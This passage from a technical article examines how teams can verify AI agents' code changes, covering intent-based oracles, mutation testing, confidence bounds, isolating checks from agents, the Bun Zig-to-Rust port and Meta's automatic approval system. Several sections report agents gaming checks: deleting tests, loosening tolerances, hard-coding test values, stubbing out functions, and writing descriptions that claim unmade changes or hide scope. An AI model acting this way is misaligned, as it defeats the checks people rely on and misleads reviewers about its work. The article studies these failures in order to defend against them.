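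3. It shortens each remaining test by deleting lines from the end for as long as the outputs still differ.
4. A model compares the difference with the title, description, commit messages and discussion, and decides whether it was intended.

For example, a pull request to SciPy, a library for scientific computing, added support for more kinds of array to `differential_entropy`, which estimates how spread out a set of numbers is. For one list of 14 whole numbers, the function's result changed from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Nothing in the pull request's title or description suggested that results should change, so Testora classed the difference as unintended. The developers had already merged the change without noticing the problem. They later confirmed that the function gave wrong results for whole numbers, and fixed it.

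By contrast, when SciPy's `logsumexp` function began returning 3.40760596444438 instead of 3.4076059644443806, Testora classed the difference as intended. The pull request was described as improving precision.

Testora found 19 regressions, six of which had already been fixed by the time Pradel checked. Pradel reported the other 13, and developers confirmed 10 of them. Several came from attempts to make code faster, which shouldn't have changed the results.

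The tool also found 11 pull requests that fixed a bug by accident. For example, one meant only to speed up a pandas function also stopped it from raising an error on missing values. That difference was unintended, but it was an improvement, not a regression. Comparing a change with its stated intention doesn't separate accidental fixes from regressions, so someone has to decide whether an unintended difference is also unwanted.

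Pradel tested the judging step separately on the 164 labeled differences. The classifier had a precision of 58%, meaning that 58% of the differences it called unintended really were. Its recall was 60%, so it recognized 60% of the unintended differences. It asks the model five questions: whether the difference is more than cosmetic, whether it is due to chance, whether the test uses only public functions, whether the inputs are legal, and whether the result matches the developer's intention. Asking only the last question found more of the unintended differences but raised far more false alarms. The approximate counts follow from the published percentages:

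| Prompt | Unintended differences found (of 25) | False alarms (of 139) |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 23 | 72 |
| Five questions | 15 | 11 |

These results justify reading the classifier's warnings, but not letting it approve changes. With five questions, it would have accepted about 138 differences as intended, of which 10 (7%) were unintended. If every difference had been accepted without asking a model, 15% would have been unintended.

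The 60% also applies only to differences that a test has already exposed, and in practice the tool must first write that test. Fu and colleagues measured the whole process on 154 pull requests, half of which had caused regressions. With its limits on change size removed, Testora identified only 22% or 23% of the regressions, depending on the model.

Their own tool, ORION, identified 64% of the regressions with the better of two models. Before writing tests, it lists the behaviors that should stay the same and those that should change. For the yt-dlp fix, the first list included posts with working videos, which led the tool to write the test that exposed the regression. When the researchers had the model write tests directly from the code change, the share identified fell to 26%.

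But ORION also flagged 34 of the 77 harmless pull requests. In 11 of the 49 cases it got right, its evidence didn't match the regression developers had reported. Claude Code, which simply analyzed each pull request, raised fewer false alarms but identified only 42% of the regressions. Fu and colleagues recommend using ORION to advise developers, not to block changes.

### Asking the engineer one question

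Meta has tried a similar approach on its own systems, which contain hundreds of millions of lines of code. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen et al., 2026) describes "catching tests", which pass on the old code and fail on the new. The failure may indicate a regression or an intended change.

The more successful of two methods for writing these tests begins by asking a model what a change is meant to do and what could go wrong. The tool then puts each possible mistake into the old code and writes a test that detects it. Finally, it runs the tests on the actual change. For the agent's tidied `split`, a model might list rounding negative totals the wrong way as a possible mistake, and a test written to catch it would fail on the agent's version.

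This method produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes it was tried on, about twice the rate of a method that ignored the change's purpose. Across all the methods compared, only 231 of 22,126 generated tests passed on the old code and failed on the new.

Most of those failures were false alarms, so Meta used fixed rules and several language models to rate them. Discarding the lowest-rated failures cut the number that people had to review by about 70%. The researchers believe this discarded no real faults. The models were right about more than 98% of the failures they dismissed, but this is weak evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, nearly all the failures were false alarms.

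Some of the rules depend on the kind of change. If its stated purpose is to refactor or to remove unused code, any specific difference in behavior counts as suspicious. So does any difference in existing behavior when a change should only add something, such as logging. In these cases the purpose sets a strict expectation that tests can check, whereas a purpose like "fix refunds" leaves much more room for interpretation.

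When a failure looked serious, the team sent the engineer a short message describing how the behavior had changed and asking whether that was expected. The engineer didn't have to read the test. Of 41 engineers asked, eight confirmed a real fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures in production. Dismissing a false alarm took at most a few minutes.

A success rate of about one in five is acceptable when a wrong guess wastes so little of the engineer's time. Becker and colleagues note that an engineer can quickly judge a value that has changed from true to false but needs much longer to judge a reordering deep inside a large data structure. They don't measure how many regressions the tests missed. The method works best when the engineer has just written the code and remembers its purpose. Someone who only asked an agent for the change may be less sure what to expect.

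### Tests that treat the new code as correct

In a catching test, the old answer counts as correct. *ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) describes a tool that takes the opposite approach. An agent writes tests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one, to protect the new behavior from later changes. If a test passes on both versions, the agent gets feedback that the test is too general and tries again. With GPT-5 mini, the tool produced at least one suitable test for 89.9% of 426 pull requests, compared with 62.0% with the older GPT-4o.

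The tool is not given a description of the issue and treats the changed code as the specification. That was reasonable in this experiment because the pull requests were genuine fixes by human developers, but it would be dangerous for an agent's change that nobody has checked. A test that requires four shares of -33 for three people would meet the tool's standard but preserve a fault, just like a snapshot recorded after the agent has finished. Haratian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure shows whether a test is sensitive to the change, not whether the change is correct.

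Such tests can still help the person approving the change, because each one gives a concrete example of behavior that changed. If they agree that the new behavior is right, they can add the test to the project's permanent tests. The examples won't cover everything, though. Four people compared 70 of the GPT-5 mini tests with the developers' own tests. On average, they judged that the generated test covered something new in 64% of cases, but that the developers' test covered something the generated one missed in 78%.

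### Can a stated intention serve as an oracle?

It makes sense to use intentions this way because the code alone can't show whether a difference is a repair or a regression. That depends on what somebody wanted the code to do. Pull requests usually already include a description, and the confirmed faults in SciPy and at Meta show that models can get useful information from it.

But descriptions usually explain what a change adds or repairs and leave out most of what should stay the same. Testora's verdict on the entropy function depended on assuming that the old results should be kept because the description didn't mention changing them. That is a sensible default, and when it fails, it usually causes a false alarm about a change that the developer wanted but forgot to mention. Vague descriptions are riskier, because a model could interpret "improve rounding in `split`" as allowing almost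 any difference, including the refund error.

Models can write incorrect oracles even from a fairly complete requirement. Ma and Eistv (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave five models plain-language requirements for ten real bugs in a Java library and asked them to write oracles without seeing the code. Depending on the model, these oracles agreed with the researchers' own on an average of 66% to 89% of test cases. This was a small pilot with older models, but if an oracle is wrong on even a tenth of cases, a person would need to check its verdicts.

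A more serious problem arises when the agent wrote the description. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) used a simple score to check 23,247 agent-written pull requests and flagged 1.7% as having descriptions that didn't match the code. The true rate is uncertain, since the score caught only 55% of the clear mismatches in a human-labeled sample. The paper also classified 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all. The most common problem was claiming a change that the agent hadn't made (45.4%). Among refactorings, the most common problem was understating the scope of the change (40.5%).

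These mismatches affect a check in different ways:

| Agent's description | What the code does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Tidy `split`" | Also reverses the shares | The check flags the new order |
| "The last diner now pays the extra cent" | Nothing new | A comparison finds no difference and passes, but a declared rule fails |
| "Refund shares now round toward zero" | Exactly that, with too many shares | A model may accept the difference as intended |

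The last row is the most dangerous, even though the description contains no false statement. If an agent notices the difference and describes it as a feature, the description matches the code, and a tool that checks only for mismatches between them would find nothing wrong. The restaurant never asked for refunds to round toward zero, but a reader can't tell that from the agent's description.

The intent therefore has to come from a source other than the change under review. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) distinguishes a summary, which describes what changed, from an intent, which explains why. The researchers withhold the code change from the model that predicts the intent, to avoid circular reasoning. Testora and the first version of Meta's tool included the code change in the model's input. This can lead a model to infer that whatever the code does was the goal, though it is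 less of a concern when a person has written an honest description.

The best source for which changes were intended is usually the request a person made before the agent started. If the request was "Tidy this function without changing its results", the refund error is a regression, whatever the agent writes afterwards. The agent can explain a difference or propose a rule for it, but a person has to approve any difference the request doesn't clearly cover. The question to that person can be as short as the ones at Meta: "A refund of 100 cents among three people used to give three shares and now gives four. Is that expected?"

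## Testing the check and keeping it independent of the agent

A person sees that question only if the check detects the extra share. Before relying on a pass, a team needs to estimate how often the check misses a regression and make sure the agent can't influence the result.

### Breaking the program on purpose

To find out what a check misses, a tester can copy the reference version, put one small error into the copy, and run the check on that copy as if an agent had submitted it. This is mutation testing, and each faulty copy is called a mutant. Tools make mutants automatically, for example by replacing `+` with `-`, reversing a comparison or deleting a statement.

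The table shows four such edits to the old `split` and the results of three checks on each. One check records a single call, another compares thousands of random bills of up to $100, and the last compares refunds as well as bills.

| Edit | `split(100, 3)` only | Random bills | Bills and refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| `base+1` becomes `base-1` | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| `base+1` becomes `base+extra` | Missed | Caught | Caught |
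| `total // n` becomes `int(total / n)` | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| `total % n` becomes `abs(total % n)` | Missed | Missed | Missed |

No check could catch the last edit. Python's remainder is never negative when the number of people is positive, so `abs` has nothing to change. That leaves three real faults, of which the checks catch one, two and three. The share is called the mutation score:

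> mutation score = faults caught / (edits made − edits that change nothing)

The missed faults are more useful than the score because each one points to a missing test. The single call misses the edit to `base+extra` because 100 cents leaves a remainder of 1. A test with a bill of 101 cents would catch it.

An edit that doesn't change a program's behavior is called an equivalent mutant. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 4% to 39% of all mutants are equivalent. They are excluded from a check's score, so if 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the check catches 80 of the rest, it scores 80 out of 90, or 89%. No tool can recognize every equivalent mutant, because no tool can always decide whether two programs behave the same way.

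Language models can help identify equivalent mutants. Shu and colleagues tested them on 3,302 pairs of Java methods and 1,088 pairs in C and found them more accurate overall than ten older techniques, especially after further training on labeled examples. But when a model wrongly labels a real fault as equivalent, the tester misses a gap in the check, so a person should still look at the mutants that survive. Whether an edit is equivalent also depends on the scope. With -3 people, the `abs` edit changes the result from an empty list to [-33, -33], but the restaurant's scope excludes that call.

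### Do seeded faults predict real ones?

A check that catches swapped operators may still miss the mistakes that agents and people make. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults in five Java programs. For 73% of them, tests that exposed the real fault also caught seeded faults linked to it. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of seeded fault, and the remaining 17% had no link to any seeded fault.

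Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) found a similar share in Google's code in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*. They took 1,502 high-priority bugs and seeded faults into the code as it was before each fix. For 1,043 bugs (70%), at least one seeded fault survived the existing tests but failed the test that developers later wrote for the bug. If the developers had seen that fault earlier, they might have written the test in time to catch the bug. Ordinary coverage measurements would not have helped, because the existing tests already ran the affected code.

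The researchers inspected 50 of the other 459 bugs. Better or additional kinds of edit might have helped with 27, but they could think of no suitable edit for the other 23. Some of those were subtle configuration errors, and others were specification mistakes. Mutation testing can show whether the tests would fail on a badly implemented algorithm, but not whether the programmer chose the right algorithm.

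The mutation score is a weaker guide than these percentages suggest. Larger test suites catch more seeded faults and more real ones, so mutation scores and real fault detection rise together even if neither predicts the other. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) compared test suites of the same size and found a weak correlation between the two. Fewer than 1% of the seeded faults behaved like the real ones. But the suites with the highest scores found significantly more real faults than randomly chosen suites of the same size.

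Seeded faults are therefore useful for improving a check, but a check that catches 90% of them will not necessarily catch 90% of real regressions. A team can get more relevant evidence by putting its own past regressions back into the code, one at a time, and counting how many the check catches.

### Trying the check on changes that only look finished

Small random edits rarely resemble a change that looks complete but skips the hard part. In *InfraDev*, Deng, Ruan and colleagues (2026) designed tests for such changes. They asked six AI models to reimplement 36 real changes to software that trains and runs large AI models. Fifteen of the 36 were meant to save time, memory or network traffic, but the developers' own tests didn't measure the saving for 13 of those.

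An AI agent wrote extra tests, called hidden probes, for the requirements that the developers' tests had missed. The researchers used the probes only if every one of them:

- passed on the developers' real change three times in a row
- failed on the code from before the change
- failed on a hollow version, in which the new functions existed but only raised errors
- failed on deliberately wrong versions that passed the developers' tests.

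One of the real changes made a program send only the model weights that had been updated. A deliberately wrong version of this change sent 65,536 entries when only 655 had changed. A test of the received values would still pass because they were correct, but the probe caught the error by counting the entries sent.

The six models made 216 submissions, and 102 of them passed all the developers' tests. The probes rejected 33 of those 102. Many of the errors involved data that persists between calls, which a test of a single call can easily miss. Of the 35 submissions with an error of this kind, 15 were caught only by the probes.

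A behavior-preservation check needs a slightly different trial, because it should accept the old code. For `split`, the team could first compare the old version with itself three times and expect no differences. The check should then reject a version that always raises an error, the agent's version that mishandles refunds, and the version that returns the right shares but reuses a stored list. If it accepts any of those, it isn't ready to use on a real change.

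### How strong are tests written by agents?

Agents can write a large test suite in minutes, but it may catch few faults even if nearly all of its tests are correct. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave six models detailed specifications of 165 command-line programs and asked for a complete test suite for each. It then ran the suites on an average of 74 seeded faults per program, each of which broke one stated requirement.

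The best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the faults, and GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%. The other four models each caught less than 40%. Misunderstanding the specifications doesn't explain the missed faults, because 96% of Claude Opus 5's tests passed on the correct program, and the programs it wrote from the same specifications passed 92% of the reference tests.

Some suites lacked the right inputs. One program accepts several files, and a seeded fault made it ignore the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests used only one file, so they missed the fault. Other tests had the right input but barely checked the output. A seeded fault made a program produce a script for the wrong command shell, and Claude Opus 5's test checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands.

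Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the working program made its tests more accurate, but the share of faults they caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Differential tests written by an agent have a similar limit. The old program supplies the right answers, but someone still has to think of testing a case such as a refund. Combining three models' test suites didn't help much either. Together they caught 59% of all the faults, compared with 54% for the best single suite.

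These faults were designed to be unusually hard to catch, and for 73% of them only one test in the reference suite failed. They also may not resemble real programmers' mistakes. The 55.5% figure is therefore a reason to measure how well an agent's tests detect faults before relying on them, but it doesn't estimate how many real regressions they would catch.

### What a run without differences shows

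Suppose the restaurant replays n real requests on the old and new versions, and every response matches. If a share p of all requests would expose a difference, the chance of drawing none of them is

> (1 − p)^n.

To find a 95% upper bound on p, set this chance to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which equals 0.05 when pn is about 3. The bound is therefore

> p < 3/n, approximately, with 95% confidence.

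After 1,000 matching requests, the restaurant can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 requests in 1,000 differ. That may not be good enough. If uneven refunds are 1 request in 500, a replay of 1,000 requests contains none of them, and so misses the refund error, with a probability of

> (1 − 1/500)^1000 ≈ 13.5%.

Reducing this to 5% would take about 1,500 requests, and reducing it to 1% would take about 2,300. The bound also gives all differences equal weight, although a refund of 132 cents instead of 100 matters more than a reworded message.

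The calculation depends on four assumptions, and any of them can fail without a visible sign.

| Assumption | How it could fail at the restaurant |
|---|---|
| Future requests resemble the sample | The team recorded a week without refunds |
| The requests are independent draws | One table split the same bill 40 times |
| The comparison detects every difference that matters | The script sorts the shares first |
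| Nobody fitted the program to these requests | The agent saw the expected answers |

Random calls from the whole scope deliberately break the first assumption. They find the refund error much sooner than replayed requests would. But if they find no differences, 3/n limits the share of random calls that differ, which may be far from the share of customers affected. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to estimate a bound when the mix of tests differs from the mix in actual use. A simpler precaution is to test bills and refunds separately, with enough requests of each kind for a useful bound on each.

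"95% confidence" doesn't mean that this particular change has a 95% chance of being good. That chance depends partly on how likely the change was to contain a regression before anyone tested it. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, introduced formulas that combine failure-free test results with such prior assumptions. A team that accepts many changes can make a similar estimate using simple proportions.

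### Bad changes among those that pass

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes and 5% of them, or 50, contain a regression. A check that misses 20% of regressions accepts 10 of the 50. If it raises no false alarms, it also accepts all 950 good changes. About 1% of the 960 accepted changes therefore contain a regression.

In general, let q be the share of submitted changes with a regression, m the share of regressions that the check misses, and f the share of good changes that it rejects. The share of accepted changes that contain a regression is

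> qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − f)).

| q | m | f | Accepted, per 1,000 | Regressions among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0% | 960 | 10 (1.0%) |
| 5% | 40% | 0% | 970 | 20 (2.1%) |
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 760 | 60 (7.9%) |
| 5% | 20% | 30% | 675 | 10 (1.5%) |

The same check can be adequate for one kind of work and inadequate for another. In the third row, it misses the same share of regressions as in the first, but a pass is nearly eight times as likely to be wrong because the agent makes more mistakes. Dristi and Dwyer's rewrites, described earlier, were a case like this, with a q of about 26%. False alarms don't let more regressions through, but they slightly raise the share of accepted changes that are regressions because the team accepts fewer good changes.

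Both q and m are hard to know. Seeded faults give only a rough idea of m, and a team may not discover a regression for months. The team can instead estimate the share of accepted changes that contain regressions by having people examine a random sample of them. By the 3/n rule, if careful reviewers examine 300 accepted changes and find no regressions, the share is probably below 1%, provided the reviewers would have noticed any.

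### When the agent has already used the check

These figures assume that the team is the first to run the check on each change. Suppose instead that the agent runs the same check before submitting, finds 40 of the 50 regressions, and repairs them correctly. The team then receives 1,000 changes with 10 regressions and runs the check again. Someone who applied the formula with a q of 1% and an m of 20% might expect only 0.2% of the accepted changes to be bad.

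But the 10 remaining regressions are the ones this check can't detect, so m is 100% for them and the share is still 1%. The second run catches an agent that skipped the check or misreported the result, but otherwise adds no evidence.

Repeated attempts can increase the chance that wrong code passes. If each wrong version has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten wrong versions passes is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. An agent that sees the failures can also produce code that gives the right answers for 1,000 fixed requests and wrong answers elsewhere, and the 3/n bound then no longer holds.

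TestSuiteBench shows how easily code can become tied to a test's exact values. An agent asked to seed a fault that a particular test would catch sometimes copied values from the test, and one such fault appeared only for three exact website names. An agent creates the reverse problem when it repairs a program only for the values in a test, because the program then passes the test but fails on other values. Deng and colleagues cite research in which AI models learned during training to pass weak tests without solving the task.

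If the agent also writes the tests, the tests may miss whatever it overlooked. In InfraDev, the models often failed to deliver a promised saving in memory, time or network traffic. Deng and colleagues could trace 11 runs that failed a test for such a saving, and the agent had written a test of that kind in only one of them.

A high mutation score doesn't rule this problem out, because the score depends on which program the tester treats as correct. Suppose an agent writes tests for its own faulty `split`, and one of them requires the wrong output, four shares of -33. If the tester seeds faults into that version, the test may catch many of them and earn a high score, even though it passes only when the regression is present. The tester should instead seed faults into the reference version, after confirming that all the tests pass there.

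An agent that can edit the check can make any change pass, for example by deleting a test, regenerating a snapshot or loosening a tolerance. It is hard to estimate from merged code how often this happens, because reviewers may already have rejected the worst cases. Removing the agent's write access to the check takes so little effort that a team doesn't need to know the exact rate first.

### Keeping the expected answers out of reach

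The team should store everything that determines the check's result where the agent can't change it. This includes the recorded outputs, the comparison script, its tolerances and list of ignored fields, and the reference version. Deng and colleagues apply each submitted change in a separate environment and replace the whole test directory with their own copy before grading. An agent may still propose new tests, but a person or a separate process should decide which to adopt.

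The inputs should also be new. The script used earlier to compare the two versions of `split` sets its random seed to 7, so an agent that reads the script can work out all 10,000 calls. The check can choose a seed after the agent submits:

```python
import random
import secrets

seed = secrets.randbits(64)
print("seed:", seed)
rng = random.Random(seed)
```

Printing the seed lets a programmer reproduce a failure. Once the agent has seen a failing input, the team should keep that input as a permanent test and draw a new set of inputs for the next attempt. If one draw exposes a difference, the team has to explain it or confirm that the agent has fixed it, even if the next draw is clean.

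Fresh inputs make it possible to allow for repeated attempts. If the agent may submit up to k versions, each tested on n new requests, the bound becomes approximately

> p < (3 + ln k)/n.

If the agent's code shows no behavior differences on 1,000 requests, the 95% upper bound on the rate of differences is 0.3%. Correcting for ten attempts, each tested on 1,000 requests, raises that bound to 0.53%. No such correction works when the agent can keep adjusting its code to the same requests.

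A check may depend on code that the agent can edit, even if the agent can't edit the check itself. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes an example from an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly an oval whose width is twice their turning radius. A seeded fault changed a speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the oval 24% too narrow. The test allowed an error of only 6%, but it passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own function, at the same wrong speed.

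Canedo replaced the calculated value with one based on published flight procedures, and the tests caught 8 more of the 46 seeded faults. After the opposite change, a sound test elsewhere in the simulator missed four faults it had caught before. These measurements come from one simulator, but in any program, comparing the actual and expected answers can't reveal a fault that changes both by the same amount.

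A differential test can fail in the same way. Suppose both versions of `split` import a shared rounding function, and the agent edits that function. Both versions' outputs change together, so the comparison misses the change. The reference version therefore has to be a complete frozen copy, including its libraries and settings.

### Taking the expected answers from another source

When an agent translates an old program into a new language, another option is to derive the expected answers from a written description. In Ahmed and Galib's *AgentModernize* (2026), a language model reads old business software and lists its rules, including unwritten ones. One such rule blocks orders for suspended accounts but still lets those customers disconnect. The system arranges the rules in a graph, with the conditions that must hold before and after each operation, and generates both the new program and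 the tests from it.

This is only partly independent. If the model misses a rule, both the new program and the tests may omit it, in which case the tests still pass. On eight invented programs of about 200 to 300 lines, the graphs captured 92.3% of the rules in a reference list. The main advantage is that a person who knows the business can read the graph and correct it before any code exists.

Ahmed and Galib also tested having the system use its own test failures to revise the code. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the revisions helped on three programs and hurt on others. The average pass rate on separate tests was about 23% with or without the revisions. For the program that handled billing disputes, the rate fell from 75.8% to 12.1% because repairing two rules broke seven others. The separate tests were the only reliable measure of this damage, so the team should keep some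 tests out of the repair process and use them only to judge the final version.

For a refactoring, the old program is usually a better source of expected outputs than a model's description of it, because running the program involves no interpretation.

### Tests that reject correct changes

A check can also be too strict. OpenAI audited tests from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and found that many of them rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Deng and colleagues found that results depended heavily on telling the agent what the tests required. On 19 of their tasks, they replaced the detailed instructions with the developers' original descriptions, which left out function names that the tests used. GPT-6 Sol had completed 10 of these tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro had completed 8 with the detailed instructions, but neither completed any with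 the original descriptions.

Strict tests also make tampering harder to recognize. If a test requires the old wording of the divide-by-zero error, the agent's tidier `split` fails even when it computes the right shares. The agent can then pass only by copying the old message or changing the test, so it may have a legitimate reason to edit the test.

A team can test whether the check is too strict by giving it changes it should accept, such as renamed variables, reordered statements and equivalent mutants. The edit from `total % n` to `abs(total % n)`, which could not reveal missed regressions, is useful here because any failure is a false alarm. If the check accepts all of 60 varied edits like these, the 3/n rule puts its false alarm rate below about 5%, as long as the edits resemble the harmless changes that agents submit.

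## Choosing which changes can merge without a human reader

Once a team knows roughly how many regressions its check misses, it can decide which passing changes to merge without anyone reading the code. Six questions help, in this order:

1. Should behavior stay the same? If only part of it should, the check covers that part and a person has to approve the rest.
2. Is there a reference version that people trust? Code that an agent wrote yesterday and nobody has examined may already contain a regression.
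3. Does the scope cover what users depend on? If the restaurant sends refunds through `split` and the check runs only bills, a pass is no evidence about refunds.
4. Has the team tested the check on faults it should catch, and kept it out of the agent's reach?
5. Can the team undo the change and its effects?
6. How much harm would a missed regression do?

If the answer to any of the first four questions is no, a person should read the change, or the team should improve the check and ask the questions again. The last two questions are best considered together, because a team can accept weaker evidence for a change that is easy to reverse.

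Reversing a change often takes more than restoring the old code. The restaurant can restore the old `split` in minutes, but it can't easily recover money it has already paid out. Releasing a change to a few users first limits this kind of damage if somebody is watching for it.

### When reading is worth the cost

The sixth question has a rough numerical answer. Let p be the chance that a change contains a regression even though it passed the check, r the chance that a reader would notice it, L the loss it would cause, and C the cost of reading one change. Reading pays for itself by catching regressions if

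> p × r × L > C.

In the earlier example, a check accepted 960 changes, of which 10 contained regressions. Suppose readers would catch 30% of those regressions, and each reading costs $40 of a programmer's time. Reading all 960 changes would catch three regressions, so catching each one would take 320 readings and cost $12,800.

The agent's `split` overpays a $100 refund divided among three people by $33.32, so it would take about 384 such refunds to lose $12,800. A single restaurant would probably notice long before then, but a company that processes refunds for thousands of restaurants could lose that much in a morning. The restaurant might reasonably merge tidied code that passes its check, while the company should have someone read it.

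This estimate leaves out other benefits of reading, such as learning how the code works. It is also unreliable for rare disasters. If a mistake could expose every customer's card number, L is enormous and nobody knows p precisely enough for a useful estimate, so a person should read the change anyway.

### What each kind of change needs

| Change | What machines should show | What a person should do |
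|---|---|---|
| Renaming | The code builds, tests pass, and no outside code uses the old name | Approve the renaming tool or rule once |
| Refactoring | Behavior matches, and the requested restructuring happened | Choose the new structure |
| Port to another language | The versions match in the form that users will run | Set the translation rules, read samples and release in stages |
| Optimization | Results match, and speed or memory use improves | Decide whether the gain justifies any added complexity |
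| Bug fix | Results change where the bug occurred and nowhere else | Confirm the corrected answers |
| New feature | Existing behavior still matches | Read the new code and judge what it does |
| Security-sensitive change | Everything above that applies, plus security tests | Read all of it, even if every check passes |

Even renaming a parameter can break code. Suppose an agent renames the parameter `n` in `split` to `people`. The random tests call `split(100, 3)`, so they all pass. But Python also lets callers pass arguments by name, and any code that calls `split(total=100, n=3)` now fails. To catch this, a tool has to search for such calls, and it can't search code that belongs to somebody else.

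Changes that affect security need a human reader because attackers choose their inputs. If the old and new code give matching responses to 1,000 random requests, the restaurant can be fairly confident that differences are rare, but an attacker needs to find only one difference.

### The Bun rewrite

The largest well-documented test of these ideas is the port of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Zig leaves programmers to free memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused repeated crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents ported 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner, who created Bun and now works for its owner, Anthropic, did much of the work with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude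 Fable 5.

The change added over a million lines, too many for anyone to read in full. Sumner therefore put most of the human effort into the process that produced them:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of memory had to remain available.
2. The agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial, then the rest. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once.
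3. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections.
4. The agents repaired about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on every platform.

When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when some agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem stopped after a few hours.

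The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the writing agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection between two programs. The library closes the connection slightly later, but Rust would have freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled, and an ordinary test might have missed the fault because the damage depends on timing.

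Bun's tests were unusually suitable for a port because they are written in TypeScript, so the same tests can run against either version. Willison (2026) considers this a crucial reason that agents could automate so much of the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. On Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents didn't skip or delete any.

Sumner still read the agents' output throughout, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and compared much of the Zig and Rust code side by side. Before merging, Sumner also confirmed that the tests were really running and tried a number of commands. Because one expert sampled the code and supervised the review, the rewrite is not an example of merging code that no person has looked at.

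### What the tests missed

By July, when Sumner published the account, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, much as `/` does in Python 2 and Python 3.

One involved assertions, which stop a program if a condition is false. Bun's Zig code had this form:

```text
assert(record_file() == expected)
```

The Rust version used `debug_assert!` instead. Zig evaluates the condition in every build, so it always calls `record_file`. Rust removes the whole line, including the call, from release builds, which are the ones users run. As a result, some web pages failed to update when a programmer edited them. Debug builds worked, so only a test of a release build could have exposed the regression.

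In another case, Bun crashed when it read certain text with an odd number of bytes, whereas the old version had ignored the last byte. A third regression came from a placeholder number that nobody had replaced. It reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded. The size of a change therefore doesn't reliably indicate its risk.

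Differential testing would probably have caught the second regression quickly, since half of all random lengths are odd. The third appeared only in an unusually large project. Comparing intermediate results, as in the Ladybird port, might have helped with some of the others, but only where both versions stored those results in the same form.

Nineteen regressions is a small number for a million new lines, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig release. But the count includes only regressions that people noticed in less than two months. Releasing in stages made the remaining risk easier to accept. Sumner merged the code in May without making it an official release, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began using it in June. The team also ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times on generated inputs, which led to about 15 more fixes that people reviewed.

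Few projects could safely repeat Bun's AI rewrite in Rust. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, identifies three requirements: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily on AI. The money is probably the easiest of the three to find; Bun's rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

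### Meta's rules for automatic approval

Most changes are much smaller than Bun's, and a company may have thousands waiting for review at once. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some changes without human review. Its requirements depend on where a change comes from.

| Source of the change | What must be true beforehand | What each change must pass |
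|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformation without AI | People have approved the transformation | Basic rules, but no AI review or risk score |
| Transformation that uses AI | People have approved its setup | Risk score and AI review |
| AI agent following a standard set of instructions | 60 days without a serious incident, with few reverts or rejections | Risk score, AI review and a daily limit |
| Person | The author has a suitable role and a team on call for problems | Stricter risk score and AI review |

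The risk score is a machine learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a serious incident. A change produced from instructions with a good record can score anywhere in the safest half, while a person's change must normally score in the safest 5%. The AI reviewer must then have a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code or refactoring without changing behavior.

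Some code never qualifies to merge without a human reader, including open-source projects and anything covered by US financial reporting rules. Approved changes from agents also wait for a set time before merging, so a person can still reject them.

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused serious incidents a fiftieth as often. Their median review time was 35% shorter than that of changes reviewed by people.

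RADAR chooses the easiest changes, so these rates don't show that it reviews code better than a person. The risk score alone could explain much of the difference. In one example from the study, the score flags 10% of changes, which include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% include the remaining 40%, so a flagged change would be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, even if nobody reviewed either.

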